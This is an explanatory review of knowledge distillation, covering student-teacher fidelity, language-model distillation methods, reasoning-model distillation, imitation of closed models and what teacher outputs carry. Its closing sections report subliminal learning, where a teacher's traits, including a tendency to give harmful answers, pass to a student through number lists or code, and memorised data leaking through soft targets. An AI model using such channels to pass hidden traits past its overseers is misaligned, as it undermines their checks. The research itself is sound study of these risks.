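Larger ensembles were easier to copy, although one might expect their outputs to be more complex. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging the outputs of more networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes.

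The transfer set could explain the mismatch between student and teacher if many different students match the teacher on it but differ from the teacher on other inputs. The gain from adding images shows that this happens to some extent. But raising the temperature, which adds no images, helped about as much as the best alterations to the training images.

Students may also need to train on images the teacher has never seen, because the teacher's outputs on its own training images may be unrepresentative. To test this, the researchers split CIFAR-100's training set in half and trained the teacher on one half. Students trained on the other half matched the teacher more closely than students trained on the teacher's half, but they were less accurate. Using both halves worked best, with about 85 per cent agreement, no better than before.

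### Failing to match the training data

That left the optimiser. A student can't match its teacher everywhere if training fails to match them even on the transfer set.

With ordinary crops and mirror images, ResNet-56 students agreed with their teachers on almost all of the training images. This is weak evidence of copying, because the teachers classified nearly all of those images correctly, and a student that had learned only the labels would have agreed with them too. When the researchers also rotated the images, turned them upside down or changed their colours, agreement on the altered images fell to between 80 and 90 per cent. With all three alterations together, agreement in self-distillation was only 60 per cent.

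Yet the combined alterations led to better agreement on the test set than some milder ones. A varied transfer set gives the student more information about the teacher's function but makes that function harder to fit.

To study the training problem, Stanton's group distilled a ResNet-20, a smaller network of the same family, into a student of identical design. They replaced the layers that keep running averages of the network's activity, because those layers can make two networks with the same weights give different outputs. The student agreed with its teacher on only 78.95 per cent of the training images after 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, and on 83.3 per cent after 5,000. The longer run also left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the extra time may not account for the whole increase. Training with Adam, another common optimiser, gave worse results.

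Increasing training from 1,000 to 5,000 epochs raised the student's agreement with the teacher by only about 2 percentage points. Even if agreement kept rising at that rate, it would take more than 30,000 further epochs to reach 100 per cent. A typical run lasts 100 to 500 epochs.

### Starting near the teacher

In self-distillation, at least one perfect solution exists, because a student with the teacher's weights gives the teacher's outputs. Stanton's group tested whether the optimiser could find this solution from a better starting point. They mixed the teacher's final weights with random ones:

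θ_start = λ θ_teacher + (1 − λ) θ_random

For example, if a weight is 0.8 in the trained teacher and −0.4 in the random network, the student's weight starts at −0.1 when λ is 0.25 and at 0.05 when λ is 0.375. The student then trained as usual.

The student's starting weights were a fraction λ of the way from random weights to the teacher's. When λ was 0.25 or less, the trained student disagreed with the teacher on many training images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100 per cent, and it stayed there for larger values. The loss can be pictured as height in a landscape where training moves downhill. A student that starts far from the teacher ends up in a different valley, where the loss is higher at the bottom, while one that starts close enough ends up in the teacher's valley.

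This is strong evidence that the optimiser, rather than the network's size, prevents an exact copy in this case. Starting a student this way isn't a practical remedy, since it requires the teacher's weights and a network of the same design. Optimisation also may not be the only obstacle, because the students that matched their teachers on almost all of the training images still disagreed with them on many test images.

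Giving the student the teacher's initial weights, from before the teacher's training, made no measurable difference to fidelity. Over ten trials, average test agreement was 77.1 per cent with shared initial weights and 77.2 per cent with separate ones, and the average KL divergence was 0.84 in both cases. Shared initial weights do matter in subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

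### When does a closer copy help?

A perfect copy has the same accuracy as its teacher, so a student must disagree with its teacher on some inputs to be more accurate. But a gain of one percentage point requires the student to disagree on only 1 per cent of inputs, far less disagreement than Stanton's group found.

On IMDB, the single teacher and its student disagreed on 13.5 per cent of reviews, and the student was 1.0 percentage point more accurate. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The student must therefore have corrected the teacher on about 7.3 per cent of reviews and introduced new errors on about 6.3 per cent, which largely cancel out in overall accuracy.

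With the five-network teacher, the student corrected the teacher on about 4.1 per cent of reviews and introduced errors on about 5.1 per cent. Perfect copying would therefore have raised this student's accuracy by a point, but lowered the first student's by a point. Greater fidelity generally helps when the teacher is clearly more accurate than the student would otherwise be, as with a large ensemble. In self-distillation it brings little or no gain, and the student may lose any benefit it got from imperfect copying, through regularisation or otherwise.

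In the CIFAR-100 experiments on self-distillation, adding synthetic images increased the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, although the gain in accuracy was slight. Even with ensembles, the student with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence most closely matched how often it was right.

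### Patient teachers

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation: A good teacher is patient and consistent*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe distillation as function matching and report that with enough training the student always catches up with its teacher.

Their teacher was a ResNet with 152 layers that had first trained on a very large general image collection. The student was a standard ResNet-50, which needs roughly a tenth of the computation. Three things had to be in place for the method to work well:

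- The teacher and the student see exactly the same version of every image, with the same crop.
- Aggressive mixup supplies many inputs that lie between real images.
- Training lasts far longer than usual.

Researchers often save computation by calculating the teacher's outputs once, on the whole image, and then showing the student random crops. If the image shows a dog but the crop contains only grass, the student still has to answer "dog". In function matching, the teacher sees the same crop as the student and provides its actual output for that input, so even a badly distorted image is a valid example of the function to be matched. On ImageNet, students with precomputed targets peaked at 78.1 per cent accuracy after 1,200 epochs and fell to 77.0 per cent after 9,600. With function matching, accuracy reached 82.3 per cent after 9,600 epochs and was still rising. The teacher's accuracy was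 83.0 per cent.

The table shows the longest runs on four smaller datasets.

| Dataset | Training images | Epochs | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy | ResNet-50 trained only on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 1,000,000 | 96.93% | 97.82% | 66.38% |
| Pets | 3,312 | 30,000 | 91.06% | 91.03% | 74.24% |
| Food | about 68,000 | 3,000 | 87.20% | 86.24% | 74.56% |
| Scenes | about 76,000 | 3,000 | 74.26% | 74.22% | 60.63% |

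These large gains show that many distillation experiments stop training too early to measure how accurate a student can become. But Beyer and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't establish that the student and teacher compute the same function. On the scenes dataset, two models with the accuracies in the table could agree on anywhere from about 48 to nearly 100 per cent of images. On the food dataset, the student was almost a percentage point more accurate than its teacher, so it can't have been an exact copy.

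The two studies measure different things, so they don't conflict. Stanton's group also tried identical inputs, mixup and longer training, which improved accuracy but left a large mismatch between the student's and teacher's predictions. Their 5,000-epoch run showed the student about 250 million images, more than the longest run on the food dataset, but it used neither mixup nor as strong a teacher. There are no measurements of agreement for Beyer's students, so the complete recipe might also produce much closer copies.

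Beyer and colleagues' results support the view that optimisation is a bottleneck. When they replaced Adam with Shampoo, a more complex optimiser, the student reached the same ImageNet accuracy in a quarter of the epochs. Beyer and colleagues suggest that a general function with many outputs is much harder to fit than a single label per image.

Long distillation runs don't help language models in the same way. Busbridge and colleagues found that a long run at best equals ordinary training, and they present this as contradicting Beyer's finding. The difference in data may again explain the disagreement, since Beyer's students reused a limited set of images and had a teacher that had seen many others.

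### Are the deviations random?

An average KL or an agreement rate doesn't reveal whether a student departs from its teacher in any particular direction. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, looked at individual examples instead. For each one, they took the teacher's top answer, found the probability u that each model gave it, and converted that probability into a confidence score:

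φ(u) = log(u / (1 − u))

The score is zero when u is 0.5 and grows without limit as u approaches 1. If the student copied its teacher perfectly, a plot of its score against the teacher's would be a diagonal line.

The points deviated from that line in a consistent way. When the teacher's confidence in its answer was low, the student's was often even lower. A probability of 0.6 might become 0.5, for example, which lowers the score from 0.41 to zero. This happened on test images in all 18 image-classification settings and on training images in 13 of them, including several with identical networks. With text, students instead tended to be more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. Four text settings, all with a teacher and a student of different sizes, did not show this pattern.

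Nagarajan's group attributes the exaggeration to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights. Gradient descent regularises a model even without a penalty for complexity, and distillation applies this regularisation twice, once to each model. In a linear model, gradient descent learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. After training for time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of a pattern of strength λ. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, its fraction is multiplied by the teacher's. If the teacher has learned 95 per cent of a strong pattern and 26 per cent of a weak one, a student that trains for the same time ends up with 90 and 7 per cent. The researchers proved that when the two have learned a strong pattern equally well, the student relies less on weak patterns than the teacher does. They observed similar behaviour in small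 neural networks.

This can help if the weak patterns are mostly noise. In one experiment, the researchers changed 20 per cent of CIFAR-100's training labels at random. The teacher fitted 99.9 per cent of these labels, right and wrong, but was less confident about the wrong ones. The student was less confident still and fitted only 95.6 per cent of the labels, yet it scored 72.7 per cent on the test set, compared with the teacher's 69.8.

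The exaggeration doesn't always help. It also appeared on ImageNet, where a student with the same architecture as its teacher had the same accuracy, 69.35 per cent. On a dataset of paired questions, the smallest student's accuracy was 82.5 per cent, below its teacher's 83.5. Nagarajan and colleagues think that the teacher's fit to its own training data is important, because when a teacher has not yet fully learned a useful pattern, its student learns even less of it. They tested this with two teachers on CIFAR-100. Distillation helped the student when the teacher fitted the whole training set and harmed it when the teacher fitted only half.

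These findings are consistent with Stanton's and show that part of the mismatch is systematic, but they don't show how much of the disagreement this systematic part accounts for. Extra confidence in the teacher's answer can't change the student's top answer, and reduced confidence does so only if another class overtakes it. Nagarajan's group also tracked only the probability of the teacher's top answer, so the results don't show how faithfully students reproduce the small probabilities that carry dark knowledge.

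### Fidelity in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for a link between fidelity and performance in language models. Their students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and their teachers up to 14 billion. They tested three distillation methods on 19 tasks in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and instruction following.

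The study measured agreement as the share of questions on which both models gave the same final answer. It measured "reasoning fidelity" by applying BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases between two texts, to the models' written solutions. A separate measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same ranking.

Distillation usually made the students' written solutions more like the teacher's, but closer imitation wasn't associated with better results. Across the six mathematics tasks, the rank correlation between agreement and performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 and was statistically significant on only two. The correlations for common-sense reasoning were weak and not significant. Reasoning fidelity was not significantly associated with performance on any task.

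The negative correlations may be weak evidence about imitation. "Performance" in these comparisons probably means improvement through distillation, since the study also reports that it falls as students get larger. A student that is already good at arithmetic has little room to improve, but it agrees with a good teacher because both are usually right. This alone could produce a negative correlation. The study also compares agreement before and after distillation without a control student trained by a different teacher, so its results can't distinguish copying from general improvement.

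The teacher's outputs matter even though the correlations are weak. When Ramesh and colleagues added a moderate amount of random noise to a teacher's logits, the students did slightly worse. With a large amount, the smallest student's mathematics score fell from 55.9 to 5.9 per cent. A student can evidently gain a lot from a teacher's probabilities without giving the same answers or writing out the same steps.

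### What a headline score leaves out

If a student can do well without copying its teacher, its score is poor evidence that it shares the teacher's other qualities. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that researchers often assume a good score shows that it does. Suppose a teacher scores well on a medical exam and also declines to answer when a patient's details are incomplete. A student could match that score but answer in every case. If the exam has no questions with incomplete details, nobody would notice the difference until people used the student.

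Wang defines the loss of a capability c as the average difference between the two models on inputs for which that capability matters:

Δ_c = E[d_c(φ_c(T, x), φ_c(S, x))], for inputs x drawn from D_c

Here T is the teacher, S is the student, φ_c is an observable sign of the capability, d_c measures how far apart two observations are, and D_c is a set of test inputs chosen to bring the capability out. In the medical example, D_c could be a set of incomplete cases, φ_c whether a model declines to answer, and d_c a score of 1 when the models differ and 0 when they don't. Both of Stanton's measures fit this formula. If φ_c is the top answer and D_c is the ordinary test set, Δ_c is one minus the agreement rate. The formula mainly adds the choice of inputs, which matters because two models may agree on ordinary questions and differ on unusual ones.

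The paper lists nine kinds of loss that may not show up in a main score. They include differences in output probabilities, poor calibration, weaker resistance to adversarial inputs, citations that don't support the answer, and changes in which requests a model refuses. Another is leakage of private training data, which distillation doesn't reliably prevent. Wang relied on earlier studies of each loss and ran no new experiments on them. In one, researchers rewrote programs without changing what the programs did, then compared the responses of distilled code models and their teachers. They found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent that had not shown up in accuracy.

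These examples show that such losses occur, but not how common they are. Wang proposes a short "Distillation Loss Statement" instead of asking researchers to measure all nine every time. The statement lists the student's intended use, the teacher's capabilities that matter for that use, the tests for them, and any losses the developers found or did not measure. He sets no universal limits, because a fault that is harmless in a toy classifier may be unacceptable in a medical assistant.

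He considers the objection that some differences are improvements. Δ_c measures only how much the student differs from its teacher, so a student that stops citing irrelevant sources has a positive "loss" on that capability. Deciding whether a difference is harmful therefore requires a standard other than the teacher, such as the true labels in Nagarajan's experiment with altered labels.

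## How does distillation work when the teacher is a language model?

A language model is a classifier of next tokens, so a student can match its output at each token as it would match an image classifier's. But people use language models for whole answers, and an answer is a sequence. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = Πₙ p(yₙ | x, y_<n)

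Here yₙ is the n-th token and y_<n is all the tokens before it. An image classifier's student can match ten probabilities per picture, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token answers, which is too many to list a probability for each.

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so a student in use has to continue text that it generated itself. The teacher's probabilities may also be hidden, because a company that sells access to a model may return only its text. Methods of distilling language models differ mainly in which model generates the training text and how much of the teacher's output the student receives.

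### Matching probabilities on fixed text

The most direct method applies ordinary distillation at every position in an existing text, such as a web page or a human translation. The teacher and the student both read the text, and the loss averages the KL divergence between their next-token distributions:

L_fixed = E[(1/L) Σₙ KL(p_T(· | x, y_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<n))], for (x, y) drawn from the dataset

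L is the number of tokens in y, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and the dot stands for every token in the vocabulary. Busbridge and colleagues trained their students this way.

Storing tens of thousands of probabilities for every token takes a lot of space, so developers often keep only the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used a top-K loss to study how unintended traits pass from teacher to student. With K = 1, this loss reduces to cross-entropy with the teacher's top token, weighted by the teacher's confidence. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. For models from different families, Tang's group compared only the tokens on which both vocabularies agreed.

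### Training on the teacher's text

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a student translator to match its teacher's distribution over whole sentences:

L_seq = −Σ_y p_T(y | x) log p_S(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible translation y, so it can't be calculated. They replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most likely translation. Finding even that exactly is too hard, so they used beam search, which extends several promising partial translations one word at a time and keeps only the best at each step. The method is as follows:

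1. Train a teacher on human translations.
2. Run beam search with the teacher on every source sentence in the training set, and keep the top translation, ŷ.
3. Train the student on these translations as if they were ordinary data, with the loss −log p_S(ŷ | x).

*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this as a special case of standard distillation over whole sentences, with a temperature close to zero. The student trains on a hard target for each sentence, without the probabilities of the alternatives.

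The table shows results for English to German, with BLEU scores against human translations. Greedy decoding picks the most likely word at each step. The last column is the average probability that each model gives to its own greedy translation.

| Model | Parameters | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of own translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
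| Student, human translations only | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, next-word probabilities | 84 million | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, teacher's translations | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

The student trained on the teacher's translations came close to the teacher's best score using greedy decoding, which made it about ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search. It translated much better than the other students but was a poor copy of the teacher's distribution. Its perplexity nearly tripled, and it put 13 times as much probability on a single translation as the teacher did. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better when it models only the translations to which the teacher gives high probability, instead of using parameters on all the others. The advantage was less clear for Thai-to-English translation, where matching next-word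 probabilities worked about as well.

A developer can draw answers at random according to the teacher's probabilities instead of taking its best answer. The average of −log p_S(y | x) over many of these answers approaches L_seq, so a large enough sample provides the same information as the hidden probabilities.

### How errors accumulate

A student trained only on text written by people or its teacher gets no training on text that contains its own mistakes. If it writes something its teacher never would, it must predict the next token from text unlike anything in the transfer set. Its predictions there are less reliable, which makes another mistake more likely.

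For example, suppose the student has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each token and never recovers from one. On average, about 5 of the first 100 tokens are off track, and about 370 of the first 1,000. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Real models fall between these extremes, but the example shows why the problem is worse for long answers. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on one set of mathematics competitions.

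Researchers disagree about how serious this mismatch is. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, cite a 2019 paper that argued it may not be critical and several others that found it leads to poor text.

### Letting the student write

Agarwal's group addressed the mismatch by training the student on its own text. In on-policy distillation, each step goes as follows:

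1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and gives its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The loss compares these with the student's probabilities.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the student, which then writes new responses.

The loss is

L_on = E[(1/L) Σₙ D(p_T(· | x, y_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<n))], for y written by the student

where D can be the KL divergence or another measure of the difference between two distributions. The gradient treats the student's text as fixed, so training changes what the student would write next at each position without calculating how that would alter the rest of the text. Agarwal and colleagues also mixed student-written and fixed text in a method they call generalised knowledge distillation:

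L_GKD = (1 − λ) L_fixed + λ L_on

Both terms use the same divergence D, and λ is the share of training text that the student writes.

Their teacher was a version of Google's T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. With λ = 1, the students' gains over their starting scores were 2.1 times as large as with older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as large in translation and 1.9 times as large in arithmetic. The method also needed less data in summarisation, where a student trained on 5 per cent of the articles and no human-written summaries beat one distilled on the full set with the summaries.

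The student has to be reasonably competent before on-policy distillation starts, because the teacher's probabilities are of little use if the student's text is nonsense. The student models in Agarwal's experiments had already trained on examples of each task. For the same reason, developers often train a student on the teacher's text before using on-policy distillation.

### Forward and reverse KL

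The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student can't match its teacher exactly. Forward KL is KL(teacher‖student), the version in L_fixed, and reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher).

Suppose a model has to give one to five stars to a film that people either love or hate. The teacher's distribution has a peak at each end, but the student is too simple to have more than one peak. The table uses invented numbers to compare two distributions the student might learn.

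| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Broad student | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.60 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student. It weights each rating by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the narrow student for almost never giving five stars. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, because it weights each rating by the student's own probability and the narrow student nearly always gives a rating that the teacher often gives. It penalises the broad student for giving two, three or four stars 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the teacher.

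Forward KL can therefore lead a small student language model to write things its teacher would almost never write, while reverse KL makes the student's answers less varied. Agarwal's group found that the best choice depends on the task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL when students learned to follow general instructions, forward KL did well in arithmetic, and interpolating between the two did best in translation.

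The choice also affects what the student needs from its teacher. A student can minimise forward KL using only text sampled from the teacher. To minimise reverse KL on its own text, it needs the teacher's probability for each token it wrote. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses this probability to give each token a score:

rₙ = log p_T(yₙ | x, y_<n) − log p_S(yₙ | x, y_<n)

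If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4, the score is −3.7 when the teacher gives it 0.01 and 0.4 when the teacher gives it 0.6. The average score over the tokens the student might write at that position is minus the reverse KL, so raising it brings the two distributions together. Tang and colleagues instead calculated the reverse KL over the full vocabulary at each position, which removes the randomness of relying on one token.

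In one example, a small student was asked how many whole ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as simple arithmetic and got it wrong, because the ice would have melted. The tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning received the worst scores. The final answer was not penalised, because it followed predictably from the text before it. The method can therefore locate a mistake within a long answer, but only by the teacher's standards, so it does not correct mistakes that the teacher shares.

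### Reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek produced small reasoning models by the simpler method, training them on the teacher's text. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters. It learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns to favor approaches that earn a reward, for example by reaching a correct final answer.

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then trained six existing open models on 800,000 examples generated with the teacher. The training used only the text of these examples, without the teacher's probabilities, and no reinforcement learning followed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench).

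| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

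The student with 32 billion parameters, a twentieth as many as the teacher, reached about 90 per cent of the teacher's score on three of the four tests. Smaller students kept much more of the teacher's performance on standard mathematics problems than on science or programming. The smallest scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model at the time, but it did worse than GPT-4o on the science and programming tests. This pattern may be partly because the two smallest students began as models specialised in mathematics.

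The last row is the closest thing to a control. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter starting model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. The resulting model did worse than the distilled version on every test, by 25.6 percentage points on AIME. As with Ba and Caruana's shallow networks, the model was large enough to solve problems much better than it learned to through direct training.

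This is strong evidence that distillation is a good way to train a small model when a strong teacher exists. However, it isn't a comparison at equal computation. The report doesn't show that the two runs used the same amount, and training the teacher from its base model took about 147,000 GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip used for this work). DeepSeek also points out that progress beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The scores don't establish how closely the students' answers or reasoning match the teacher's.

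### Comparing the costs

Results from the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's open models, come closer to a fair comparison. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from the team's 2025 technical report for a student that had already trained on teacher-written text and scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation instead raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours.

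A likely reason for the difference is the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem typically gives one score for an entire solution, however long, while on-policy distillation gives a score for every token. The teacher can also score the beginning of a solution before the rest is written.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with its own software. Training on 400,000 teacher-written responses brought a student with 8 billion parameters to 60 per cent on AIME, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts brought it to 70 per cent. The company estimates that achieving the same improvement with more teacher-written text would have taken 9 times as much computation if the text already existed, and 30 times as much if it had to be generated.

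That estimate extends a trend from 400,000 responses to 2 million, and the company acknowledges that the trend might not hold. The cost also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the actual teacher had 8 billion parameters because that size worked slightly better. This agrees with Bao and colleagues' finding that teachers much larger than the student gave no further benefit. Neither comparison counts the cost of training the teacher.

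On-policy distillation can also fail. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for success. The teacher and the student need compatible "thinking patterns", and the teacher, even if it scores higher than the student, has to offer abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover.

### Imitating closed models

Users of a closed model can't see its weights and may see only its text. In early 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that users had posted online.

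In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But imitation didn't improve the models' results on tests of factual knowledge, programming or general problem-solving, even with more data.

The imitators had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original open model also used one only 13 per cent of the time, while the imitator did so 81 per cent of the time. That was almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself, at 83 per cent. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. A confident, well-organised answer could be completely wrong, and the crowd workers often didn't notice.

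Imitating a single skill worked better. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 20 before imitation and 15 after training on general conversations. When trained instead on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test, it scored 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. The scores count only exact matches with the expected answer, so learning to chat may explain some of the drop, and learning to answer in a few words may explain some of the gain.

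Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a small amount of further training mostly teaches it how to use that knowledge. They conclude that open developers should build better base models instead of relying on imitation.

This conclusion doesn't extend to every ability. DeepSeek's students also learned from a teacher's text, but they improved at solving problems with checkable answers, which style alone can't achieve. They started from stronger models than the students in Gudibande's paper, and their training examples contained long written reasoning as well as answers. The results fit the earlier explanation better than the paper's title. A capable base model can learn from text how to use its knowledge, but a few hundred thousand examples are unlikely to supply all the facts it lacks.

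### How much can text reveal?

In principle, anyone who samples enough of a teacher's answers can estimate all its output probabilities from the text alone, but this is slow. Estimating a probability of 0.01 to within about 10 per cent of its value takes roughly 10,000 samples of the next token from the same context, whereas the teacher's logits give the value after one run. In practice, a student never collects that many samples for each prompt. It gets a few answers to each of many different prompts and has to generalise from them, and it may do so differently from its teacher.

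The provider of a closed model can hide its written reasoning as well as its probabilities. DeepSeek's students trained on the teacher's reasoning, so their scores don't show what a student could learn from final answers alone. Without the probabilities, an imitator also can't score the student's tokens as on-policy distillation does. It could still ask the closed model to grade or compare the student's answers, an option Gudibande's group mentioned but did not test.

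It can be hard to tell whether a developer has deliberately copied a rival's model. Gudibande's group collected ChatGPT outputs for its general training data from public sources, without sending any requests to OpenAI. Such outputs can also end up in the web data developers use to train base models, so a similar style is weak evidence of deliberate copying.

The same problem affects claims that a model learned to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek therefore repeated its reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for a conventionally trained version. DeepSeek ran this experiment itself, but the result supports the claim that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning without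 examples from an existing reasoning model. It doesn't establish what text DeepSeek-R1 itself was trained on.

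## What else do a teacher's outputs carry?

Hinton and colleagues valued a teacher's small probabilities because they show which classes the teacher treats as similar. But the teacher computes all its outputs with the same weights, which hold everything it has learned. This can include facts that follow no pattern and preferences unrelated to the current input, and some of these also reach the student.

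### Memorised facts

In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, Freya Behrens and Lenka Zdeborová gave random inputs random labels, so a teacher could get the labels right only by memorising them. They split the teacher's examples into two parts, trained a student on the teacher's soft targets for one part and tested it on the other. No rule connects the two parts, so a student trained on the labels alone can only guess the held-out labels.

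In a small demonstration with three classes, each student trained on 60 per cent of the examples. Students given soft targets got about 50 per cent of the held-out labels right, while those given hard targets got about 30 per cent, roughly what guessing would give.

A linear teacher with two classes shows where the information comes from. As in the earlier example with two weights, enough logits determine all the teacher's weights. Suppose a teacher with 1,600 weights has memorised 2,016 random labels, and the student receives its logits for 80 per cent of the examples, or 1,613. The student can then recover every weight, so it also gives the teacher's answers on the other 403 examples. In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiment with 1,600 weights, accuracy on the held-out examples passed 99 per cent at about this point. With fewer logits, the student recovers only part of the teacher, but this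 can still be enough to beat guessing.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained a copy to assign 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to 1,000 random classes, then distilled it into students of the same design at a temperature of 20. Guessing would be 0.1 per cent accurate.

| Share of the sequences used to train the student | Accuracy on the held-out sequences |
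|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

A high temperature makes this kind of copying easier, but students then also copy the gaps in what the teacher has learned. In another experiment, networks were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Some teachers stopped training after memorising their examples but before finding the rule. At a temperature of 10, their students could recover all the memorised sums that the researchers had held back. But on sums the teacher had never seen, the students did as badly as the teacher, even after training five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft targets were almost the same as hard targets, and students with enough examples found the rule that their teachers had missed.

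When Behrens and Zdeborová set the lowest probabilities in each soft target to zero, accuracy on the held-out examples fell. They suggest that a student trained on only the teacher's top few answers may not learn the memorised facts. Their results show that leaving a record out of the transfer set doesn't guarantee that the student won't learn it. But all these datasets were artificial, so it's unclear how much a student would learn about, say, a medical record that its teacher had memorised.

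### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. The main experiment works as follows:

1. Give a language model an instruction such as "You love owls." This model is the teacher.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
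4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than it did before training, although it never saw the instruction or any text about animals. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and give "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's answer. Cloud's group also passed on traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, through computer code and written reasoning.

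To test whether training on any list of numbers would change a model's favourite animal, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the average probability of naming the target animal rose by 9.1 percentage points after training on the biased teacher's numbers and did not change after training on the control teacher's.

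Another possibility is that certain numbers are somehow associated with owls. Cloud's group tested this by shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its responses, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order and their connection with the prompts. Transfer fell sharply. The group also found that the preference did not pass between models with independent starting weights. If the numbers contained a hidden message about owls, we might expect another capable model to pick it up.

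### Learning digits from noise

Cloud's group also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few auxiliary outputs that don't correspond to any class. The teacher trains on MNIST using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and trains only to match the teacher's auxiliary logits on images of random noise, so it never trains on digit images or the teacher's digit logits.

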